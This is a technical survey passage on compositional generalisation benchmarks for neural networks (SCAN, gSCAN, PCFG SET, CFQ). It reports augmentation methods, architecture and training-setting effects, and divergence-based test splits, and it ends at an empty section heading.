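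GECA added 395 examples to a "jump" training set of 12,620. This raised the accuracy of an LSTM with attention from zero to 87%, and the same method raised it from zero to 82% on "around right". On NACS, the scores were 67% and 82% respectively. The generated data included roughly 385 of the "jump" test commands, or 5%. Bastings and colleagues had already shown that 32 such commands are plenty, so learning from the generated data was easy for the network, and the difficult inference was in the swapping rule that produced it.

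GECA needs less built-in knowledge than an equivariant network because it isn't told which words are verbs. But it still depends on every verb in SCAN being a complete command. Andreas points out that without the one-word examples for "walk", "run" and "look", GECA would generate no examples with "jump" and accuracy would fall to zero. *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization* (2020) replaced GECA's handwritten rule with a learned model that recombines examples, and its best version did only slightly worse than GECA on these two splits.

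Katrapati and Shrivastava (*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, 2025) rewrote the existing examples instead of adding new ones. They drew on construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories in which speakers store partly filled patterns such as "the Xer the Yer". Their program searches the training commands for templates with open slots, preferring those whose outputs keep a similar length when the words in the slots change. It then replaces the words in the slots, and the matching actions, with numbered placeholders. For example, "jump twice" and "walk twice" can both become "W1 twice". After the network produces its output, the program puts the original actions back.

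A Transformer trained on this data scored 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". These scores are modest, given that the placeholders can make a new verb look exactly like a familiar one. The program matches words to actions through a lexicon of one-word commands, so it relies on the same feature of SCAN as GECA. Some failures came from bad templates. For example, "turn around right" and "walk around right" look alike, but their outputs follow different patterns.

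### Adding more verbs

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) that ordinary networks can solve the "jump" split without any of this machinery. They added verbs to the language, such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk". They kept the test set unchanged and the training set no larger than before, with "jump" still appearing only once, by itself. As they added more verbs, the accuracy of both LSTMs and Transformers rose to nearly perfect.

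In a harder variant, Transformers were trained with 100 ordinary verbs and ten that appeared only in isolation. The best model got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. Adding ordinary verbs helped only if most of them appeared in several longer commands, and listing their translations alone did not work.

Patel and colleagues found that the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the number of verbs increased. A plausible explanation is that a network can memorise the behaviour of three verbs separately, but with a hundred it is easier to learn one pattern for all of them. This would also explain why larger networks, which can memorise more, generalised worse in these experiments.

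This solution leaves more for the network to learn than any of the others, because the data never shows "jump" in combination and the architecture doesn't mark it as a verb. Patel and colleagues contrast this with GECA, which generates examples of "jump" in longer commands, so they argue that a good score no longer demonstrates compositional generalisation. That seems right about the network alone, though GECA and the network together do generalise from the original data. The results with added verbs also change the interpretation of the 1.2%, because they show that these networks could form a category that a new verb could join, but that three verbs were too few for them to do so.

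A further experiment helps to explain why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump". Patel and colleagues kept the original split but changed the translation of "jump" from JUMP to WALK everywhere. The input word was as unfamiliar as before, but its output now appeared in thousands of training examples. A Transformer scored nearly 100%. Most of the difficulty of the "jump" split therefore seems to come from producing an unfamiliar output symbol.

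Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, added verbs automatically by making numbered copies of existing ones, such as "walk0" with the action WALK0. Fifteen copies raised a Transformer's accuracy on "jump" from 3.5% to 63.7%. They also penalised the network for giving a slightly altered command the same output as the original. The penalty imitates the human expectation that a new word has a new meaning, which Lake and colleagues had observed in their experiment with coloured circles. Together, the two changes raised accuracy to 74.0%.

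### gSCAN: commands in a grid world

By 2020, a model by Liu and colleagues had reached 100% on every SCAN split, according to White and Cotterell. The model is a network with an added memory that learns by trial and error to identify the function each phrase expresses. It was less clear whether such solutions would work beyond SCAN. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) suspected that many of them exploited peculiarities of SCAN. The group included both creators of SCAN and the inventor of GECA.

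Their dataset, gSCAN, pairs each command with a grid containing coloured circles, squares and cylinders in four sizes. A network receives both and must output the actions that carry out the command. The correct output for "walk to the small circle" depends on the circles' positions and relative sizes. Walking "cautiously" means looking both ways before every step. Objects of the two larger sizes are heavy and take two "push" actions to move one cell.

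Methods that depend on local substitutions fail because of these features. In SCAN, replacing "walk" with "jump" in a command only changes each WALK to JUMP in the output. In gSCAN, replacing one word can change the target object, the route and the number of actions. Ruis and colleagues judged that the equivariant network and the model that separates syntax from meaning could not be applied without major extensions. GECA could be applied without them, so they compared it with a baseline that combines LSTMs with a convolutional encoder for the grid.

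| New in the test set | Baseline | With GECA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic (random split) | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| Yellow squares referred to by colour | 55.0% | 34.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Small" for a circle of a size never called small before | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Pushing a square known to be heavy only from pulling it | 92.5% | 86.0% |
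| "Cautiously", after one example | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 11.8% |
| Longer action sequences | 2.1% | not tested |

The baseline passed only the random split and the one on heavy squares. GECA helped only with red squares, where swapping phrases such as "red circle" and "red square" creates the missing kind of example. The networks had learnt less than some of the middling scores suggest. When a command named the colour of the small circle, the grid contained two circles of that colour, and the baseline's 53% accuracy was about what guessing between them would give. The 55.0% for yellow squares is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 39 points, so it is a poor guide to how any single network performed.

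The baseline scored zero on south-western targets, even though its attention was usually on the correct cell. In 63% of cases the route ended in the correct row or column. Typically it went all the way west or south and then failed to turn. Reaching such a target takes a pattern of turns that no training example contains, so the network seems to have identified the destination but been unable to produce the new sequence of actions.

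*Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that Transformers do better than the original recurrent networks on four of the benchmark's splits: yellow squares, red squares, relative size and heavy squares. It adds that the GECA scores may therefore be out of date. These four splits mainly require the network to pick the right object or apply a familiar pattern of actions to it. The paper does not list improvements on the direction, adverb and length splits, which all require action sequences of a new form.

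## PCFG SET: nested string operations and five separate tests

SCAN's grammar has no recursion, and some of its splits test two things at once. For example, the length split also withheld the combination of "around" with "thrice". Hupkes and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They thought researchers disagreed about whether neural networks are compositional partly because different researchers meant different things by "compositional". So they took five ideas about compositionality from linguistics and philosophy, turned each into a separate test, and ran all five on one artificial language, PCFG SET.

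### The grammar and the ten operations

An input in PCFG SET consists of strings of symbols and instructions for editing them, and the output is the edited string. F₁ stands for operations that take one argument and F₂ for those that take two:

- S → F₁ S | F₂ S , S | X
- F₁ → copy | reverse | shift | swap | repeat | echo
- F₂ → append | prepend | remove_first | remove_second
- X → X X | A | B | C | …

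The table gives the interpretation function. Its examples apply the first six operations to "A B C D" and the other four to "A B , C D".

| Operation | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| copy | the string unchanged | A B C D |
| reverse | the string backwards | D C B A |
| shift | the first symbol moved to the end | B C D A |
| swap | the first and last symbols exchanged | D B C A |
| repeat | the string twice | A B C D A B C D |
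| echo | the string with its last symbol doubled | A B C D D |
| append | the first string, then the second | A B C D |
| prepend | the second string, then the first | C D A B |
| remove_first | the second string only | C D |
| remove_second | the first string only | A B |

Because S appears on the right-hand side of its own rules, operations can nest to any depth. The language needs no brackets, since each operation takes a fixed number of arguments. In "echo append C , prepend B , A", the innermost phrase, "prepend B , A", gives A B. "append C , A B" then gives C A B, and "echo" repeats the last symbol, so the output is C A B B. A network that processes the input from left to right receives "echo" first, although it is the last operation to apply.

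### Matching English and discouraging memorisation

The rule probabilities determine how long and how deeply nested the inputs tend to be. Hupkes and colleagues wanted both properties to resemble those of English sentences, so they parsed the English half of a large translation corpus and recorded the length and tree depth of each sentence. They then generated many PCFG SET inputs with random rule probabilities and sorted the inputs and the English sentences into bins by length and depth. They kept inputs from each bin in proportion to the number of English sentences in the matching bin. They then estimated the rule probabilities that best fitted the remaining inputs and used these to generate the dataset, which resembles English only in length and depth. The training inputs have about 18 tokens and five operations on average, with maximums of 71 tokens and 35 operations.

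They also designed the data to discourage memorisation. Jiang and colleagues argue that SCAN's combinations are easy to memorise because it has few verbs, whereas PCFG SET has an alphabet of 520 symbols. Each string in an input has at most five symbols, but there are about 38 trillion possible five-symbol strings. Of roughly 100,000 input-output pairs, 85% are for training, 5% for validation (checking progress during training) and 10% for testing. No string argument occurs twice in the data, so even the ordinary test set requires a network to apply the operations to new strings.

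Hupkes and colleagues trained an LSTM network with attention, a 15-layer convolutional network and a six-layer Transformer, each three times for up to 25 passes through the data. They copied the settings from machine translation systems instead of tuning them. They warned that their results illustrate the tests and do not support general claims about the three architectures.

| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
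|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set (accuracy) | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity (accuracy) | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity (accuracy) | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, both synonyms common (consistency) | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, one synonym rare (consistency) | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism (consistency) | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation (peak) | 68% | 79% | 88% |

All three networks handled inputs with a single operation almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. "Repeat" was hard for all of them, probably because it doubles the length of the output. "Reverse" was hard for the LSTM and the convolutional network but not for the Transformer, which doesn't have to process symbols in order.

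### Systematicity and productivity

The systematicity test withholds four pairs of neighbouring operations from training: "swap repeat", "append remove_second", "repeat remove_second" and "append swap". The operations still occur in other combinations. For example, training may include "repeat reverse remove_second A B , C D", because "reverse" separates "repeat" from "remove_second". Every test input contains at least one withheld pair.

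The Transformer's accuracy dropped from 92% on the ordinary test set to 72% on inputs containing the new pairs, and the other two networks' accuracy dropped more. The Transformer's accuracy also varied between pairs, from 80% on the two that end in "remove_second" to 53% on "swap repeat". Part of the drop may be due to input length rather than the new pairs, because long inputs are more likely than short ones to contain one of the four pairs, which probably makes this test set harder than the ordinary one.

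Hupkes and colleagues favour another explanation, that the networks divide the input into larger units than the grammar does. A network that often sees "repeat copy" could learn it as one operation. This would not hurt its performance on the ordinary test set, where training has covered every pair, but it would not have learned the separate operations it needs for a new pair. The networks struggled with the split even though Vegner and colleagues judge that it requires only weak systematicity, which is an easy test by Hadley's standards, since each operation has probably occurred in training in most of the positions it takes in the test.

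For the productivity test, Hupkes and colleagues trained the networks on inputs with up to eight operations and tested them on inputs with nine to 35. The ten operations form 100 pairs, so the 81,000 training inputs almost certainly covered all of them. The test therefore isolates the effect of length better than SCAN's length split does.

To check whether long inputs are difficult even for networks trained on them, Hupkes and colleagues looked at how networks trained on the ordinary data, which includes long inputs, did on inputs with the same number of operations. The LSTM and the convolutional network did about equally badly with either kind of training, so their scores of 30% and 31% mostly reflect the difficulty of long inputs. The Transformer did better when it had seen long inputs in training, so its 50% is clearer evidence of a failure to extrapolate. Stopping too early was not the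 main problem for any of the networks, and only 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers and 8% of the Transformer's were unfinished pieces of the right answer.

### Substitutivity

If the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement, replacing a part with a synonym should not change the meaning of the whole. Hupkes and colleagues introduced synonyms for four operations, such as "repeat_syn" for "repeat". They measured consistency, the share of cases in which a network gives the same output before and after the replacement, whether or not that output is correct.

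In the easier version, the synonym replaced the original word in a random half of its occurrences. The Transformer and the convolutional network were almost always consistent, and their vectors for the two words were close together. The LSTM was consistent only 80% of the time, although the two words occurred in the same contexts equally often.

In the harder version, the synonym appeared only in inputs with one operation, which made up 0.1% of the training data. This resembles the "jump" split, yet the Transformer was consistent in 90% of cases. One likely reason is that the output of "repeat_syn A B" consists of ordinary symbols, so the network does not have to produce the kind of unfamiliar output symbol that made "jump" hard.

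A network can also be consistent because both of its answers are right, without relating the two words to each other. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where at least one answer was wrong. In those cases, the Transformer was consistent 34% of the time, the LSTM 14% and the convolutional network 9%. They concluded that none of the networks really treated the words as synonyms. The criterion is demanding, since a single differing symbol in a long wrong answer counts as an inconsistency, but the results show that most of the 90% came from getting both answers right.

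### Localism

Composition is local if the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, regardless of what surrounds the phrase or how those parts were built. Arithmetic works this way: you can replace (2 + 3) with 5 in any sum. The localism test makes a network process an input in the same way. For "echo append C , prepend B , A", the experimenters first give the network "prepend B , A" alone. If it answers A B, they next give it "append C , A B", and then "echo" followed by the result. They compare the final string with the network's answer when it receives the whole input at once. The procedure takes five steps on average.

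The Transformer gave the same answer both ways in only 54% of cases, although it got 92% of the ordinary test inputs right. To find out why, Hupkes and colleagues examined 300 cases in which the step-by-step procedure had gone wrong. The most common cause was a string of more than five symbols. A network might answer "reverse echo A B C D E" correctly but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same output. String arguments in the training data never exceed five symbols, but the step-by-step procedure produces longer ones all the time, and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. The ordinary test set never contains these longer arguments, so a network can have high accuracy on it and still score low on localism.

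Hupkes and colleagues then applied single operations to longer and longer strings. The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols. The Transformer's declined more gradually and reached zero beyond nine, while the convolutional network still got some strings of 12 or 13 right. The correct outputs were no longer than those in training, so the networks were able to produce outputs of the required length. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learnt fully general versions of the operations, and that copying three symbols and copying five might be separate skills for them.

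That conclusion seems right, especially for the LSTM, but it concerns string length. It is weaker evidence about whether composition inside the network is local, because a network that processes the whole input at once never has to write out an intermediate result as symbols and read it back. Passing the test wouldn't establish locality either, since a network that answered every input correctly would score 100% whatever procedure it used, including one like the running total that GRUs seemed to keep in the arithmetic experiments. Finding out how a network combines operations requires looking inside it. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) does this by isolating the parts of a Transformer responsible for each of the ten operations and comparing them. Some overlap would make sense, since "repeat" amounts to copying a string twice.

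Whether a network for natural language should be local is also debatable. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, point out that "dates" means different things in "these dates are perfect for our dish" and "these dates are perfect for our wedding", and readers need the rest of the sentence to know which meaning is intended. Partee's definition permits this, because it doesn't restrict how far away the relevant information may be. Idioms are a harder case, because the parts of "raining cats and dogs" contribute little to its meaning.

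Dankers and colleagues tested Transformers that translated from English to Dutch. Changing one noun before the "and" in a sentence often changed the translation of the part after it. They examined 900 inconsistent pairs of translations by hand. In the systematicity tests, about 40% of the changes involved a mistake in one of the translations, such as translating "donut" as the Dutch word for "donkey", but 38% were harmless rephrasings and 16% reflected real ambiguities in the English. The same networks were sometimes too local and translated idioms word for word. Localism is a fair requirement for PCFG SET because its designers made every meaning local, but a low score on English would need this kind of inspection before it counted as a failure.

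### Overgeneralisation

Children learning English sometimes say "goed" instead of "went". Many linguists take such errors as evidence that the child has learnt a rule, because nobody around them says "goed". The last test checks whether networks make the same kind of error. Hupkes and colleagues chose four pairs of operations and gave each pair an irregular meaning whenever the two occurred together in training. For example, "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but the training data gave A B C C. The exceptions were rare, at 0.1% of the occurrences of the less common operation in the pair. During training, the researchers recorded how often the network gave the regular answer to these inputs.

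At the peak of its overgeneralisation, the Transformer gave the regular answer for 88% of the exceptions. The Transformer and the convolutional network later switched to the irregular answers, whereas the LSTM often stopped giving the regular answer without learning the irregular one. The networks' behaviour depended heavily on how common the exceptions were. At an exception rate of 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised, and at 0.01%, the LSTM and the Transformer never learnt the exceptions.

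The peak is reasonable evidence that a network has learnt a rule, since the training data never contained the regular answer for these pairs. The test therefore resembles the systematicity test with misleading examples added, so it is odd that the Transformer scored higher here (88%) than on the systematicity test (72%). However, the two tests use different pairs of operations, and accuracy on the withheld pairs varied by 27 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the difference.

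Overgeneralisation is harder to treat as a measure of how compositional a network is. The peaks rank the three networks in the same order as their ordinary accuracy and lie 4 to 11 points below it, so they may mostly reflect how well each network applies the rules in general. A network that was merely slow to learn rare examples would also overgeneralise for longer. Hupkes and colleagues accept that more overgeneralisation is not always better, because a good learner also has to master the exceptions.

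### How training choices changed the scores

The warning about untuned settings was justified. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retrained Transformers on PCFG SET and four other benchmarks, changing only choices that researchers usually regard as minor. The other benchmarks included COGS, which tests translation of English sentences into logical forms, and CFQ, which tests translation of questions into database queries. Both are covered in later sections.

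The first choice was how to represent position. A standard Transformer adds a vector for each word's absolute position, such as "seventh", to the word's own vector. Relative encoding instead makes attention depend on the distance between two words, such as "three to the left", which stays meaningful in longer sequences.

They also tried a form of Universal Transformer, in which all layers share weights. If a network carries out successive operations in successive layers, a layer with its own weights learns only the operations it performed in training. Sharing weights makes every operation available at every layer. The table shows average accuracy over five runs for the four combinations, with dashes where training was too unstable to report.

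| Benchmark | Earlier result | Absolute | Absolute, shared | Relative | Relative, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 87% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 65% | 78% | – | 85% |
| SCAN, training up to 26 actions | 0% | 30% | 21% | 72% | 100% |
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66% | 57% | 77% | 64% | 81% |
| CFQ, new combinations | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
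| Mathematics, adding and subtracting | not comparable | 89% | 94% | 91% | 97% |
| Mathematics, place value | not comparable | 12% | 20% | – | 75% |

The 100% on SCAN is for a version of the length split that allows training sequences of up to 26 actions, so that training covers the combinations missing from the original split. With the original limit of 22, both kinds of relative Transformer scored 20%, which is about what a network would score if it could handle the length but none of the missing combinations. Csordás and colleagues likewise concluded that relative encoding largely solves the problem of when to stop, and that unseen combinations remain difficult.

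The stopping rule for training mattered most on COGS. The original COGS experiments ended training once performance on a validation set stopped improving, a common practice called early stopping. When Csordás and colleagues disabled this in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%. The original set-up was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 gave a final accuracy of 2.5%.

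A third choice was the relative size of the word and position vectors, which an absolute Transformer adds together. The usual method multiplies the word vectors by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Csordás and colleagues instead divided the position vectors by √d and changed the random starting values of the word vectors. On PCFG SET's productivity split, the usual method averaged 47% and theirs averaged 65%. On COGS, the usual method averaged 78% and theirs 80%, while leaving out the scaling gave 62%.

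Csordás and colleagues credit the first improvement on PCFG SET, from 50% to 65% on productivity and from 72% to 87% on systematicity, simply to training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. Their own figures make this doubtful. With the usual scaling, which Hupkes and colleagues had used, the longer training averaged only 47% on productivity and 75% on systematicity, with large differences between runs. The gain therefore seems to have needed both longer training and different scaling, and perhaps the new learning rate as well.

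### Choosing a model without seeing the test

These improvements had gone unnoticed partly because researchers normally compare settings on a validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and keep the test set for the end. On these benchmarks, almost every reasonable model scores close to 100% on such a validation set. The four Transformers in the SCAN experiment all scored 100% on validation, but between 21% and 100% on longer commands. Researchers therefore could not use validation scores to choose the network that would generalise best, and early stopping could end training while accuracy on new combinations was still rising.

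Researchers can also go wrong by selecting models on their loss, the quantity that training minimises. For each output token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so confident mistakes add a lot to it. On COGS and CFQ, accuracy on new combinations rose during training, but so did the loss. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would therefore have meant choosing an early, less accurate one. Csordás and colleagues separated the CFQ test items and found that the loss fell on items the network got right at some point in training but rose faster on the others.

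Csordás and colleagues propose that each benchmark include a second validation set that also contains new combinations, ideally easier ones than those in the test set. Without one, researchers have to choose settings blindly or look at the test results. Csordás and colleagues looked at the test results in their analysis of COGS, and where they had tried several scaling methods, they reported the best. Their scores therefore show what a Transformer can achieve with well-chosen settings, and someone who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse.

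### What this means for comparisons between architectures

Hupkes and colleagues' Transformer beat their LSTM by 19 points on systematicity and 20 on productivity. Csordás and colleagues then raised the Transformer's scores by 24 and 35 points by changing its settings and design. They did not retune the LSTM or the convolutional network, so we can't tell from these results how the three would rank at their best. The original scores are sound as measurements of three particular networks, but weak evidence about what Transformers or LSTMs in general can learn. It is also unclear whether a Transformer that scores 96% on systematicity would do any better on localism, which Csordás and colleagues did not test.

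Architecture still matters, but at the level of design details within these families. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) independently compared small Transformer designs on twelve datasets. Their baseline scored 43% on PCFG SET's systematicity split and 17% on productivity. Their best version scored 83% and 63%, using relative position encodings, shared weights, more and larger layers, and a decoder that could copy symbols directly from the input. When they rebuilt their model in another programming framework, they could not reproduce some results until they matched the default starting weights and the placement of a normalisation step.

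However, none of their designs scored above 2% on SCAN's "jump" split, and accuracy on CFQ's new combinations barely improved in either group's experiments. The changes that helped so much on PCFG SET suit a task that repeatedly applies a few familiar operations, but they do little for a network that has to use a symbol it has seen only in isolation.

The form of the output can matter as much as the network. *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2021) trained a Transformer to compute one step at a time, using each result as the next input. The localism test requires a similar process, but this network was trained on the intermediate steps. With relative positions, it scored over 90% on both the systematicity and productivity splits.

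## CFQ: measuring how different the test combinations are

In every split described so far, a researcher chose by hand what to withhold, whether a verb, a pair of operations or a range of lengths. These splits are hard to compare because they have no common scale for how new the test items are. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google defined one, a measure of how much the combinations in the training and test data differ. They then used a program to search for splits with the highest values. They built a dataset for this purpose, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), and also applied the method to SCAN.

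### Generating questions from recorded rules

CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. Each is paired with a query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The queries are in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. A network takes the question as input and must output the query. Placeholders such as M0 stand for the names of people and films, so the network doesn't have to learn them. "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" becomes a search for an x that meets five conditions: x directed M0, x directed M1, x edited M0, x edited M1, and x is male. Each of the two verbs applies to each of the two films, which gives four of the conditions, so translating word by word would not work.

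The program that generates the data uses 443 rules, whereas Keysers and colleagues used 38 to rebuild SCAN in the same way. Of these rules, 211 are grammar rules, which build a question together with its logical form, a formal expression of its meaning. Another 17 rewrite the logical form, and 21 turn it into SPARQL. The remaining 194 supply facts, such as which Freebase property represents directing a film.

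The grammar is unification-based, meaning its categories carry features and a rule applies only where the features agree. For example, one rule for "who" questions requires a verb phrase in the past tense, so the program can generate "who directed M0" but not "who direct M0". A plain CFG would need a separate category for each combination of features. For the questions alone, the richer notation is mostly a convenience, since *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (Goodwin, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) gives an ordinary CFG that covers all of them.

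For each question, the program records which rules it applied and which applications depended on which others as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. It then selects questions from a large random sample so that they cover as many different rule combinations as possible and are spread evenly over levels of complexity. It also runs each query on Freebase and drops the question if no real names fit. A few strange questions remained, including one about "a Dutch film producer's country of nationality's employee", because Freebase has a single entry for a country and its government.

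### Atoms, compounds and divergence

The atoms of CFQ are the individual rules. The compounds are subgraphs of the recorded graphs, meaning groups of rule applications that build on one another. In a simplified example, the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same verbs, names and question patterns, but in different combinations.

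Keysers and colleagues want atoms to be about equally frequent on both sides of a split, and compounds to differ as much as possible. If a network then fails, a lack of practice with individual rules is an unlikely reason. To measure both properties, let pₖ be the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient is

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no item in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C₀.₅, and compound divergence is 1 − C₀.₁.

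The choice of α greatly affects the divergence. Take two items with shares P = (0.1, 0.9) in training and Q = (0.9, 0.1) in the test set. With α = 0.5, the coefficient is √(0.1 × 0.9) + √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so the divergence is 0.40. With α = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 + 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.85, so the divergence is about 0.15. The table adds two cases in which one item is missing from one of the two sets.

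| Training shares | Test shares | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Compound divergence therefore depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often it occurs there or whether it is absent from the test set. As α approaches 0, the divergence approaches the share of test compounds that never occur in training. At α = 0.1, very rare compounds still count as partly missing, since a training frequency of 0.00001 raised to the power 0.1 is about 0.32.

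Large compounds contain smaller ones, so a plain count would include the same novelty several times. Keysers and colleagues reduce this repetition by weighting each occurrence of a subgraph. If a subgraph occurs inside one particular larger subgraph 60% of the time, that occurrence has a weight of 0.4. A subgraph that never occurs outside the larger one has a weight of zero.

### The most divergent splits

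To build a split, a program starts with two empty sets and adds questions to them in turn, each time choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to escape a dead end. The starting point is random, so the same targets can produce many different splits. Keysers and colleagues made three maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) splits for each dataset, with atom divergence limited to 0.02. Those for CFQ have about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. The measure also allowed them to compare their splits with older kinds:

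| Split | CFQ atoms | CFQ compounds | SCAN atoms | SCAN compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| New output patterns | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Longer outputs | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| MCD | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.73–0.74 |

A split that withholds whole query patterns, an established way of testing systems that write database queries, barely differs from a random split of CFQ on this measure. SCAN's "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit, because "jump" is far rarer in training than in the test set. By this standard, it is not a clean test of new combinations. However, networks did well on the "turn left" split, which has an atom divergence of 0.07, so a difference in atom frequencies does not alone make a split hard.

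The method needs a record of the rules used to generate each example, and questions written by people have no such record. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted the method to these questions by defining atoms and compounds on the output alone. In a query about geography, for instance, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound.

### Baseline results and typical errors

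On a random split of CFQ, an LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer scored between 97% and 99%. On the three MCD splits, they averaged 14.9%, 17.9% and 18.9%. The same change of split on SCAN lowered their scores from almost 100% to 6.1%, 1.1% and 1.2%. Poorly chosen settings probably don't explain the CFQ scores, because all four Transformers that Csordás and colleagues later tested also scored about 20% on CFQ's new combinations.

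Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate divergences, at steps of 0.1, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for between 81% and 88% of the variation in accuracy in a linear fit (R²), while the ratio of average lengths in the training and test sets accounted for only 11% to 22%. Length still has some effect. Training queries in the MCD splits are between 16% and 27% shorter than test queries on average, and a split by output length produced lower accuracy than its compound divergence would predict.

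The most common error on the first MCD split was leaving out a condition. All three networks failed in every run on the question about the male film director, and Keysers and colleagues show an output that lacks "x edited M1". The training data had 1,432 questions that joined two verbs, as in "Did M0 edit and direct M1?", and 909 that joined two objects, as in "Did M0 edit M1 and M2?", but none that did both. The networks had seen many examples of each conjunction, so this failure suggests a missing rule much more strongly than SCAN's "jump" result does.

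### Splits of equal divergence can differ in difficulty

Despite the strong correlation, accuracy differs widely between some splits with almost the same compound divergence. The Universal Transformer scored 37.4% on MCD1 but only 8.1% on MCD2 and 11.3% on MCD3. Goodwin and colleagues investigated this with a simpler task, training a dependency parser on the same questions. A dependency parser marks how words relate to each other, for example that "actor" is the subject of "edit".

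The parser got every relation between content words right in 99.9% of questions on the random split, 96.6% on MCD1, 71.4% on MCD2 and 56.8% on MCD3. These scores are far higher than those for writing queries, which suggests that much of the difficulty of CFQ comes from something other than working out a question's grammar. But the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because parsing is an easier task and the parser predicts each relation separately instead of writing a long sequence. The order of difficulty also differs from that for writing queries, with MCD3 the hardest split for the parser and MCD2 the second hardest.

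Goodwin and colleagues then checked whether MCD1 contains fewer new constructions, but the three splits have similar proportions of unseen constructions at every size, and similar distances between their training and test distributions. Fewer than seven constructions seemed to account for most of the parser's difficulty. Compound divergence therefore predicts average accuracy over many splits well, but it predicts accuracy on a single split poorly, because that depends heavily on which few constructions end up in the test set. The relationship may not hold on other data, since Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that accuracy can rise with compound divergence.

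### Pretraining and specialised models

By 2020, several specialised networks had nearly solved the "jump" split. In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested whether this progress carried over to the MCD splits. They chose CGPS, a refinement of Russin and colleagues' design with separate vectors for word order and word meaning. They compared it with T5 models of 60 million to 11 billion weights. T5 is a Transformer pretrained to fill gaps in a large body of English text, and they fine-tuned it by continuing its training on SCAN or CFQ.

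| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, MCD average | CFQ, MCD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 98.8% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| T5-small, without pretraining | 1.4% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| T5-small | 84.1% | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| T5-base | 99.5% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| T5-11B (largest) | 98.3% | 9.1% | 40.9% |

CGPS did worse on CFQ than ordinary networks that score close to zero on "jump". It also fell behind them at moderate divergences, so its poor results cannot be explained only by the MCD splits being too hard for any network. Its design suits tasks in which each output symbol translates one input word, and Furrer and colleagues had to add extra input tokens before it could produce SPARQL. The memory-based model that had solved every older SCAN split also scored 100% on SCAN's MCD splits, but Furrer and colleagues expected it to need substantial changes for CFQ.

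Pretraining helped most on "jump". Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining places similar words close together, so that a network can substitute one for another. This fits the earlier finding that "jump" had no near neighbours in Lake and Baroni's network. It would also explain the smaller gains on CFQ, where substituting a word is rarely enough. They analysed one MCD split from each dataset by length. On both, T5-small scored zero on sentences longer than any in training, with or without pretraining. Larger models did not overcome the length problem. On SCAN's length split, T5-small scored 19.4% without pretraining and 10.9% with it, and the largest model scored 2.0%.

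### More data and more rules

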